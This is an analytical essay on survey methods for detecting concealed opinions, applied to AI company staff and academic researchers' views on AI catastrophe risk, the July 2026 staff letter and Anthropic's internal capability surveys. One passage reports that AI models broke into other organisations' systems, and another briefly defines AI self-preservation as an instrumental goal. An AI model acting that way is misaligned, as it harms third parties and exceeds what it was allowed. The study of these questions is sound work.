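Men gave much the same answers in both versions, as did women in relationships. Single women also gave their writing skills the same rating in both, which suggests they were not simply being modest in front of others.

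The experiment included only 60 single women, about 17% of the class. If nobody else changed their answers, a drop of $18,000 among them would lower the class average by about $3,000, which a researcher could easily miss. A survey of AI staff would have the same problem if the pressure fell mainly on a small group, such as people whose visas depend on their employer.

The "anonymized" answers weren't anonymous to the career adviser, who saw every student's answers in both conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of being seen by classmates as well. Some women may have exaggerated their willingness to travel to impress the adviser, and Bursztyn and colleagues say only that the private answers are "perhaps more likely" to be the true ones.

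In a second experiment, answers depended on who might hear them. Single women chose between hypothetical jobs after hearing that an instructor might discuss their choices with their small group. In all-female groups, 79% preferred a job with faster promotion and a lot of travel to one with slower promotion and no travel. With male peers, the share was 42 percentage points lower. An AI engineer may likewise give one public answer in front of her manager and another in front of colleagues who work on safety.

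### What students say about politics

Pay and travel are matters of preference rather than opinion. The best experiment on opinions is in Braghieri's *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), which covers 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses. In three waves between 2019 and 2023, the students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on topics such as Confederate statues and reparations for slavery.

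The public group read that about 200 other students would see their individual answers, and that the university's recruitment system already held their names. In the last wave, a second screen displayed the student's first and last name. The private group in that wave read that other students would see only aggregate answers. According to the study's registration, *PC 3* (Braghieri, 2023), this group also read a promise that nobody, "not even the research team", would match up individual answers.

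On all eight sensitive statements that appeared in every wave, the public group's average was closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. The shifts were small, ranging from 0.11 to 0.33 points on the ten-point scale and averaging about 0.2. No single shift was statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of statements. An index of sensitive opinions moved by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on which statement Braghieri left out, and these results were borderline significant. Answers on dull topics, such as import tariffs and school uniforms, hardly moved.

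The earliest version of the study, a working paper with the same title (Braghieri 2021), reported a shift of 0.24 standard deviations after the first wave, nearly twice the later figure. That wave had only 320 students, and effects found in small samples often shrink when researchers collect more data.

An average shift of 0.2 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one student in ten moved by two points. The second seems closer to the truth, because independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats. Democrats may have had less room to move, since they were nearer the acceptable end of the scale. But if that were the whole explanation, the parties' shifts should have differed most on statements where many Democrats chose the most extreme answer, and they did not.

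Braghieri also found that students' private answers were a better guide than their public ones to their party and to their donations to a group that campaigns for transgender women to take part in women's sports. He used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that it was 30% to 50% lower for public answers.

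This is useful evidence that the private answers were more honest. If anonymity had merely made students careless, their answers should have predicted their party and donations less well. The share of Democrats and the average donation were similar in both groups, so different kinds of students don't seem to have dropped out of each.

### Why the average gap cannot correct one person's answer

Braghieri explains the results with a model in which people weigh approval against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with prevalence, the payoff from making a statement x is

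k · s · r · E(b | x) − c(x, b).

Here b is the person's private opinion, with higher values for more acceptable views, and E(b | x) is the opinion that listeners infer from the statement. The letter k stands for how much the person cares about approval, s for how sensitive the topic is, and r for the share of the relevant audience that will hear the statement. The last term, c(x, b), is the discomfort of saying something other than what one thinks, which is zero for an honest statement.

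In the model, nobody misreports if s·r is below a certain threshold. Above it, some people do, always towards the acceptable view. So a researcher who tells respondents that five colleagues will see their named answers may find no gap, even though the same people would misreport if a newspaper's readers were going to see them.

Misreported answers can still be informative. If every engineer at a company understates her worry by exactly one point on a five-point scale, a listener can add the point back. But if only some engineers do this, the listener cannot tell whether a stated "3" is an honest 3 or a disguised 4. Braghieri calls this scrambling. He also describes pooling, in which people with different private opinions all make the same acceptable statement. In both cases, a listener who knows the average gap still cannot tell what any particular speaker believes.

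Listeners may not know whose statements to discount. When Braghieri asked other students to forecast the results, they judged the average shift fairly well, but most did not realise that politics was the main reason some people shifted more than others. They treated public agreement with certain statements as a much stronger sign of a speaker's ideology than it was.

### What named answers bound

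Subtracting one figure from the other measures concealment exactly only if the anonymous answers are true. Let πₐ be the share who report a belief anonymously and πₙ the share who report it by name. Each figure has its own sensitivity bias, δₐ = πₐ − π\* and δₙ = πₙ − π\*, so the gap is

πₐ − πₙ = δₐ − δₙ.

Suppose 40% of staff hold a belief, 30% admit it anonymously and 20% admit it by name. The gap between anonymous and named answers is 10 points, but the named answers understate the belief by 20 points, because another 10% of staff conceal it even when they answer anonymously.

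In their review of misreporting, Bursztyn and colleagues say that public answers can serve as an upper bound for socially desirable responding. If nearly everyone exaggerates in the same direction, the public figure for an admired trait is at least as high as the true one. Anonymous answers do not provide a lower bound, because some people want to think well of themselves even when nobody else will know their answers. The upper bound applies only to the audience in the study, and it fails if some respondents hide alarm while others hide doubt.

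In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web survey and checked their answers against the turnout register. False claims of having voted came to 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% online. Removing the interviewer cut false claims by a third, but the researchers could detect the rest only by checking the register. The web survey was not fully anonymous, but even anonymity does not guarantee honesty, as the cheating in the dice-prediction game showed.

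People may hide their opinions too. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people substantially under-reported both LGBT identity and anti-gay views even in anonymous and very private conditions. However, they used a kind of list experiment, so the doubts about false positives with that method also apply to their result.

### Why promises of anonymity can fail

A dishonest researcher can promise anonymity as easily as an honest one, which makes the promise what economists call cheap talk. Respondents have some reason for suspicion. In 2013, researchers showed that the apparently anonymous worker numbers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people take surveys for pay, could reveal workers' identities. In another study, fewer than 23% of people who used various forms of randomized response trusted it to give them complete anonymity, although more than 79% said they fully understood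 the instructions.

Background questions can make respondents identifiable even when researchers sincerely promise anonymity. If a survey of a company's 1,000 staff records which of 20 teams, five pay grades and two genders each person belongs to, there are 200 possible combinations, with an average of five people in each. Recording years of service in four bands raises the number of combinations to 800, with an average of 1.25 people in each. A manager with a staff list could then identify many of the respondents.

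If staff doubt that their answers are anonymous, the gap understates how much they conceal. In the extreme case, staff who believe that management will read everything give the same reassuring answer in both groups. The gap is then zero, just as it would be if everyone were honest in public.

Saying more about confidentiality can make respondents less candid. An employee who reads three paragraphs on encryption may conclude that the next question is dangerous, and answer guardedly or skip it. Bursztyn and colleagues advise researchers not to emphasise anonymity in ways that signal danger, and to test beforehand whether respondents believe the promise of anonymity. They describe the evidence on privacy's effects as limited. People seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers assure them of anonymity, but hiding people's identities from the experimenter made no significant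 difference in a study of money-sharing games.

Complete anonymity can also make people careless, because nobody will ask them to justify an answer. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes et al., 2012) tested this in three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable traits, but it consistently made their reports less accurate.

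Carelessness can create a gap without any concealment, because random answers pull the anonymous figure towards 50%, as they do in a list experiment. If 10% of staff hold a belief and a fifth of the anonymous group answer at random, the anonymous figure is 18%. If everyone in the named group answers carefully and honestly, their figure is 10%, and the 8-point gap looks the same as one caused by concealment. A placebo item in both groups would help to detect careless answers.

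### When the public answer is false

The case that people gave false public answers is strongest when researchers randomly assign them to answer anonymously or by name, nearly everyone answers, and both groups take the question to be about what they personally believe. If the gap is then 20 points, at least 20% of the named group, apart from sampling error, gave an answer they would not have given anonymously. Calling those answers false also requires some evidence that the anonymous answers are true, such as the donations in Braghieri's experiment.

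Public statements outside an experiment often answer a different question from the one in an anonymous survey. An engineer might write in the survey that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but say at a conference that nobody has good evidence for any particular figure. She can sincerely mean both, because the survey asked for her hunch and the conference audience wanted something she could defend. A company spokesman is a clearer case, since listeners know he is giving the company's position.

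One way to tell the difference is to imagine showing the engineer both answers and asking whether she stands by them. If she replies, "That was my guess, and I can't prove it," the two answers are compatible. If she had instead told the conference that the chance was below 1%, and now explained that she said so because her manager was in the room, it would be hard to avoid calling the public answer false.

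An attributed answer can be false even when the motive for giving it is good. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses an adviser who wants exactly what her listener wants but fears that an honest report would make her look biased. She may lie now so that the listener will trust her later, and if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. A safety researcher would be doing the same thing if she called a risky model acceptable to keep her credibility for warning about a more dangerous one.

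## What could these methods show about staff at AI companies?

Staff at AI companies have stronger reasons than most people to conceal what they think, because their employer can dismiss them and many own shares in it. Yet in July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a public letter about the dangers of moving too fast, and two of the largest companies endorsed it. Researchers first have to work out which beliefs staff would now want to hide.

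### Who is listening, and what an honest answer can cost

The most obvious social referents are managers and colleagues, who may prefer different answers. Investors matter more than they used to. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI is preparing its own offering. If an employee's remark about catastrophe frightened buyers, she and her colleagues could lose money on their shares. The press is a fourth audience, because a reporter can turn a private worry into a headline about the company.

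The best-documented cost is financial. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns from inside AI companies, says he put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites a forum post claiming that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

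In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that block criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names.

The Information reports that OpenAI has since dropped the non-disparagement requirement and updated its whistleblowing policy, after similar steps by Anthropic. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing such protections. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report concerns in good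 faith, even without being certain of a violation.

These protections may not cover a survey answer. Whistleblowing rules mainly protect people who report wrongdoing, but an engineer who tells a researcher that she expects a catastrophe is giving an opinion and may not know of any wrongdoing. The rules also help only if she believes her employer will follow them.

An employee answering a survey has some reason to doubt that her answers would stay private. AIWI describes reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and identify which employees had seen the leaked information. Nobody has reported that a company used such a tool on survey answers, but staff who know about it could reasonably wonder whether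 one would. A long written comment would give the tool much more information for identifying its writer than a number from one to five.

Staff who speak openly may lose money or their jobs. Some also keep quiet because they want to stay involved in decisions, as interviews for a 2024 report to the US government suggest.

### What staff have said in private

The State Department commissioned that report from Gladstone AI, a small company whose staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes the results. Gladstone published extracts from the interviews without naming the speakers or their companies. One person complained of a lax approach to safety, and another thought their employer could not contain a highly capable system. Jeremie Harris,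 Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke out publicly.

The interviews show that some staff told outsiders things in 2024 that they would not say under their own names, but not how many staff did so. Gladstone did not draw a random sample of company staff, and people with worries had more reason to talk to it than people without them. Gladstone also chose which remarks to quote in a report that recommended government action. The interviews were not strictly anonymous, since the interviewers presumably knew whom they were talking to. Nobody put the same questions to similar people on the record, so there are no attributed answers to compare with the interviews.

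AIWI has since collected 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, in which insiders took concerns to journalists anonymously. It contrasts them with six cases, some lasting most of a decade, in which people gave their names. The ratio of 16 to six doesn't measure concealment either, because AIWI selected the 22 cases from more than 70, and many concern what a company did, such as shortening its safety tests, rather than what staff believe about the future of AI.

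A survey could do better, and AIWI has started one with Coventry University. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, with questions about concerns that staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they can use. All the questions are optional, including the one about where the respondent works. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

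The survey has an awkward problem, which is that AIWI must establish that respondents work at these companies without finding out who they are. It uses four checks:

- it recruits through routes that give some indication of who is responding;
- it looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey;
- it asks trivial questions that only somebody inside these organisations should be able to answer;
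- it removes responses that contradict themselves.

These checks would probably stop a casual prankster, but a recent ex-employee could easily pass them, and a new recruit in a distant office might fail the trivia. Even a few impostors can distort the result. Suppose 300 employees respond and 30% of them say they have kept a concern to themselves. If 30 outsiders also get through and 90% of them say the same, the figure rises to 35%.

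The checks may also make respondents less trusting. On its page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be consistent, for example if the first is about data on the person's device and the second is about data on their answers. But these respondents build software, and some will notice the apparent contradiction.

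AIWI tells staff that it will not rank companies, so they cannot help or hurt their employer by slanting their answers. This is a sensible attempt to remove a motive for lying, but it does less to make the respondents representative. An invitation from a whistleblowing organisation is likely to appeal most to people with something to report, so even honest answers would not show what share of all staff have concerns. They could still show which obstacles concerned staff face, which seems to be what AIWI mainly wants to know.

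### The letter of July 2026

The largest public statement by AI company staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

The letter had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, and more than 1,300 by early September, according to Nolan. Signers could withhold their names, and nearly a quarter of the first-day signers chose to show only their employer. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub copy of the list made that day, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones.

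All 1,134 people agreed to the same statement, and the list contains no information about people who agreed but didn't sign, so the 24% is not an anonymous–attributed gap. The list does show that hundreds of staff saw some drawback to attaching their names. Fear of the employer can't easily explain all of these cases, since dozens of the anonymous signers work at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed by name. Some may not have known that he would, though, and others may have been worried about online abuse, a visa application or a future employer.

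The open letter's signers were a small share of the workforce. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an estimate that divides early signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

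The last share is probably too high, because the signers came from all of Google, including its cloud and hardware businesses, while the staff figure seems to cover only DeepMind. More importantly, the 90% of Anthropic staff who didn't sign weren't necessarily opponents. They may have disagreed, been afraid, been on holiday or never seen the letter, so the shares are at best lower bounds on support.

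Signatures on the letter do not even give a clear lower bound on alarm, because people with very different views signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world is in "a deadly race". Dean Ball, who also works there, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan for it. Another OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping". This is a real example of the pooling that Braghieri describes, and the letter's wording encouraged it. Mowshowitz considers the wording deliberately ambiguous and approves of it, because he thinks a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

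Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, is less forgiving. He suspects that outsiders will take "emerging risks" to mean problems such as models that hack other companies, while the signers mean the end of humanity. If he is right, the signers have hidden part of their view without lying. An analyst who compared the letter with an anonymous survey on extinction would find a gap, but could not tell how much of it came from the wording.

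### When the employer endorses the alarm

The reaction to the letter makes it hard to keep the usual assumption that AI staff are more worried than they admit. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic supporting the idea of pacing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the petition's language.

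Concern about the pace of AI is now an approved answer for OpenAI and Anthropic engineers who have their employer in mind, so those who privately think the danger is exaggerated have a new reason to keep quiet. Sensitivity bias on a general question about AI risk could therefore be positive at these two companies, meaning that more people claim to be worried than really are. The employer's preference is less clear at Meta, which declined to comment on the letter, and at Google, which did not immediately respond to Gold. A survey that pooled all four companies might combine biases in opposite directions.

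Researchers therefore can't assume that a higher estimate of general alarm about AI is a more accurate one. If a list experiment at Anthropic gave a higher or lower figure than a direct question, the difference would not show on its own what staff were hiding.

A company can agree that the world needs a way to slow down and still dislike hearing that its own next model should not go ahead, so its endorsement does not make every kind of alarm safe to express. I expect staff to still hide alarm about their own company's next model, and the public resignations offer some support for this.

 

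Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, signed the July letter by name. In September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". The second statement goes much further than the first. He may have held back while he was employed, or he may have changed his mind over the summer, when both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Resignations like his come only from people alarmed enough to leave, so they cannot show how common a view is among those who stay.

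Two colleagues who stayed then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, named statements by senior people would overstate the average worry at the company, even if they are all sincere. A junior engineer may also feel less free than a team leader to repeat what Hubinger wrote.

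### Anthropic's surveys of its own researchers

Anthropic also surveys its own staff about what its models can do, and the answers affect its safety decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, reports that the model did so well on most of the company's tests of independent research ability that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill. Anthropic surveyed its researchers instead.

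METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment by an organisation that tests AI systems, examines Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because its model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic based this claim about the model mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The question was whether the model had at least an even chance of becoming a "drop-in" replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR noted that one of the 16 never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and expected Anthropic to correct its risk report to make this clear.

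Going back to anyone whose answer is unclear can be innocent, and with so few respondents, a company has a good reason to do it. "Drop-in" and "modest" are vague, so a researcher who first says "perhaps" may have imagined a year of engineering work. Her second answer would then be better than her first.

But the same researcher knows who is asking, and can guess which answer would make the release easier. If a manager asks why she said "perhaps", she may take it as a request to reconsider. All four conditions for a false answer could hold, and an outsider who saw only her revised answer could not tell whether she had clarified her view or yielded to pressure.

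Following up only with people who gave one of the answers distorts the result, even if nobody pressures them to change it. Suppose four of 16 researchers really think the model could replace a junior colleague. One of them misreads the question and says "no", while two of the other 12 misread it and say "yes", so five say "yes" in total. If the company contacts only those five and two correct their mistakes, the final count is three instead of four, because nobody asked the researcher who mistakenly said "no" to reconsider. Contacting everyone, or a random selection from both groups, would avoid this.

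Even if 15 randomly chosen researchers all gave the same answer, up to 18% of their colleagues could disagree, at the 95% confidence level. Indirect methods cannot help with samples this small. With 16 respondents and a true share of 10%, a list experiment of the kind described earlier would have a standard error of about 46 percentage points, and a crosswise question would have one of about 23.

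The employer may also prefer different answers to different questions. It can advertise staff reports that a model makes them much more productive, but reports that a model could replace a researcher create a safety problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, about a later model, suggests that a third party should ideally survey or interview the staff instead. This would put some distance between respondents and their employer, as long as the third party did not hand over individual answers.

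### How the methods would fare inside a company

The shortage of respondents is worst for the list experiment. If one in five of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 staff took part, the study could reliably detect concealment only if it exceeded about 15 percentage points, and it could reveal almost nothing about a single team. Also, if two colleagues compare lists and find that only one includes an item about catastrophe, they will know what the survey is for, and word could reach the whole office before most people have responded.

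A crosswise question needs fewer respondents. Their technical skill should reduce honest mistakes, but it also makes them better at spotting weaknesses in the method. If the harmless question is about the respondent's own birthday, the human resources department already has the answer and could decode any reply it obtained. A mother's birthday is safer, and a private coin toss leaves no record.

Skilled respondents could also manipulate the estimate. Suppose 50 unworried people in a survey of 1,000 want the company's staff to look alarmed, perhaps because they favour regulation for other reasons. If they all answered "yes" to a direct question, they would raise the estimate by 5 percentage points. In a crosswise survey whose harmless question has a 25% chance of a "yes", they could all say "different" and raise it by 7.5 points. In a list experiment, about 25 of them would see the long list.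 If those 25 all answered "five" when their honest answers would have averaged two, the estimate would rise by 15 points.

Employees who own shares might understate their concern, because these methods hide individual answers but not the overall result. A headline that 40% of a company's staff secretly expect a catastrophe could hurt a share sale without identifying any of them. One person's answer barely changes the total, so an employee would gain little personally by lying, but many might still lie out of loyalty to colleagues.

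The Bayesian truth serum looks weakest, because its bonuses are tiny beside the equity that some staff could lose, but its prediction question is worth keeping. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another AI company, said he signed the July letter because it helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Similarly, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff wrote a 2026 letter on military AI partly so that employees would know where others stood. If staff had predicted their colleagues' views before and after such a letter, researchers could see whether it corrected a mistaken belief about what everyone else thought.

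A randomized comparison of anonymous and named answers would be the most informative design. Researchers could recruit staff away from work, so that they wouldn't need a company's permission, and tell a random half that their names would appear beside their answers. Many in that half would probably refuse to answer. About three-quarters of the July signers gave their names, but they had chosen to sign a cautious statement that their employers largely welcomed. Researchers would learn more by asking whether the respondent's own employer should delay its next model, and by counting refusals as carefully as answers.

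## What could they show about academic AI researchers?

Academic AI researchers are easier to survey than company staff because they publish under their own names and usually give an email address. Two groups have each collected thousands of direct answers about AI risk, mostly by writing to people who had published papers, some of whom work in industry. The results look contradictory, but the surveys asked different questions, and the same people could have answered both honestly. The difference therefore doesn't show that researchers hid their views in one of the surveys.

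### One survey finds 10% and another finds 3%

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. Respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

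AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers disagree enormously, since a quarter of them put the probability at 1% or less, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

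The median doubled, but opinion may have moved much less. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can rise from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes half.

Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. The share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

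Suppose a professor thinks that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and is almost certain to fill the next election with fake videos. She could honestly answer "10%" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of catastrophe and "misinformation" when the UCL team asks what worries her most. If every researcher were like her, AI Impacts would find that all of them saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the UCL team would find that none of them named it as their biggest worry.

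AI Impacts' own results show the same ordering. In the fourth round, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a similar pattern in a much smaller survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most thought the main dangers came from how people use AI.

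Part of the difference comes from how the UCL team sorted the answers. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts' question covers both extinction and severe disempowerment. Because some answers fell into more than one category, the three together total at most 8.4%, still far below half.

Some respondents may also have made up a probability on the spot. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the 2023 survey, reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has hardly thought about a subject is unlikely to name it as their greatest worry, but will probably give a probability when asked for one.

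Unfamiliarity can explain low concern too. Severin Field wrote to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 answered, two-thirds of them academics. Among the academics, 30% knew at most the name of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and 70% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these ideas. Perhaps they would have worried more if they had known the arguments, or perhaps people who are already worried read more about the subject, but neither explanation involves concealment.

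Field's results also show how much respondents' apparent concern depends on the statement they see. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a journalist could cite the first figure to report alarm or the second to report calm.

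### The dispute over the questions and who answers them

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from the perspective of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. He thought that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

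Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that it asked the extinction question in several ways, and that every version produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence against the charge that one strange phrase created the result. Dietterich's point about assuming superhuman machines doesn't apply to the main extinction question, which doesn't assume them. But all the versions mention extinction or something like it, so comparing them can't show how much the subject itself influences people, and the UCL question is more informative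 about that.

The argument about who responds is harder to settle. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the people who did respond were more junior or more eager to be heard. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts gives a rate of only 4% for a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that appears to be the UCL one, so using that survey instead would not remove the problem.

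AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only worried people by describing the topic in its 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample. The 5% median among people who had barely considered the topic is stronger evidence against a sample skewed towards worried people, because they had little reason to use the survey to spread alarm.

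That evidence doesn't cover sceptics who, like Dietterich, stay away. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions about the survey might explain about 10% of refusals, though it considers this unlikely. Suppose AI Impacts invited 100 people in 2024, of whom ten answered and nine refused because they found the subject absurd. If the other 81 were just busy and would have answered like the ten, the share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall from 51% to about 46%. The median would drop below 10%, but a large minority would still be worried.

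The busy people might not resemble the respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an extreme example of how self-selection can affect results. Before an event at Harvard University, attendees answered a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They weren't a sample of AI researchers, and they answered more than two years after AI Impacts' respondents, but much of the difference between the two groups' answers probably comes from who chose to attend.

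An indirect question would not solve either problem. A list experiment that mentions extinction still brings it to mind, and randomized response, which uses a coin toss or similar device to hide individual answers, cannot recover the opinions of people who never took the survey.

### What academics might hide, and from whom

A professor with a permanent post is harder to fire than an engineer and usually has no shares in an AI company to protect. But she needs reviewers to accept her papers, funders to pay for her students and colleagues to take her seriously.

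An academic researcher might hide her alarm if her colleagues regard talk of extinction as unscientific. Van Erven's remark shows that some researchers are willing to call it unscientific in public. A doctoral student who privately expects a catastrophe may therefore write only about "robustness" until his examiners have passed his thesis.

A student could also have a reason to hide doubts about AI risk. Some funders support academic work because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a student who depends on their money may hesitate to call the danger negligible. The safest opinion to express could even change from one of his papers to the next, since reviewers at an AI safety workshop might prefer concern and those at a general machine-learning conference might prefer that he not mention the risk.

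Interviews suggest that researchers' opinions vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading AI companies that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate. The two groups may have seen different evidence, or sceptics may be more likely to stay in universities. People in both groups may also have told the interviewers what their colleagues would expect to hear.

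How freely academics answer also depends on how private they think a survey is. AI Impacts wrote to researchers individually and paid many of them $50, so some may have assumed it could link their answers to their names. But it published only totals and unnamed forecasts, which a head of department would struggle to trace. The UCL team quoted written answers without naming the respondents, though a close colleague might recognise a complaint the respondent often makes.

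Field's survey recipients included about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, as well as participants in a Cambridge fellowship he was affiliated with. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship. They could easily have pictured a colleague who cares about AI safety reading their answers, which may have made them less willing to express doubt.

Reviewers and funders, though, would have no obvious way to learn what most academics told any of these surveys, so those academics had little reason to misreport their views. Concealment seems more likely in grant applications, seminars and published papers, where the audience knows who is speaking. If so, what academics say publicly may differ greatly from what they tell a survey, but a list experiment or a crosswise question may uncover little that direct questions missed.

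### Asking scientists about fraud

Researchers have tried indirect methods on scientists, mostly to study misconduct, as in the psychologists' survey with the Bayesian truth serum. The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity used randomized response to ask academics in all fields whether they had fabricated or falsified data or results in the previous three years. Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) received 6,813 completed questionnaires and estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated something and 4.2% had falsified something, with margins of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

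The response rate was about 21% at the institutions that supported the survey, and many universities had declined to support it. Honest researchers may have been more willing to take part, or people angry about fraud may have been. The estimates are also small enough that careless answers could produce them. In a design like the crosswise model, where people answering at random appear to have a prevalence of 50%, fewer than 9% of respondents would need to answer at random to produce an estimate of 4.3%, even if nobody had fabricated data. The estimates could also be too low, because guilty researchers may have lied despite the protection. Nobody has records of undetected fraud to check the estimates against.

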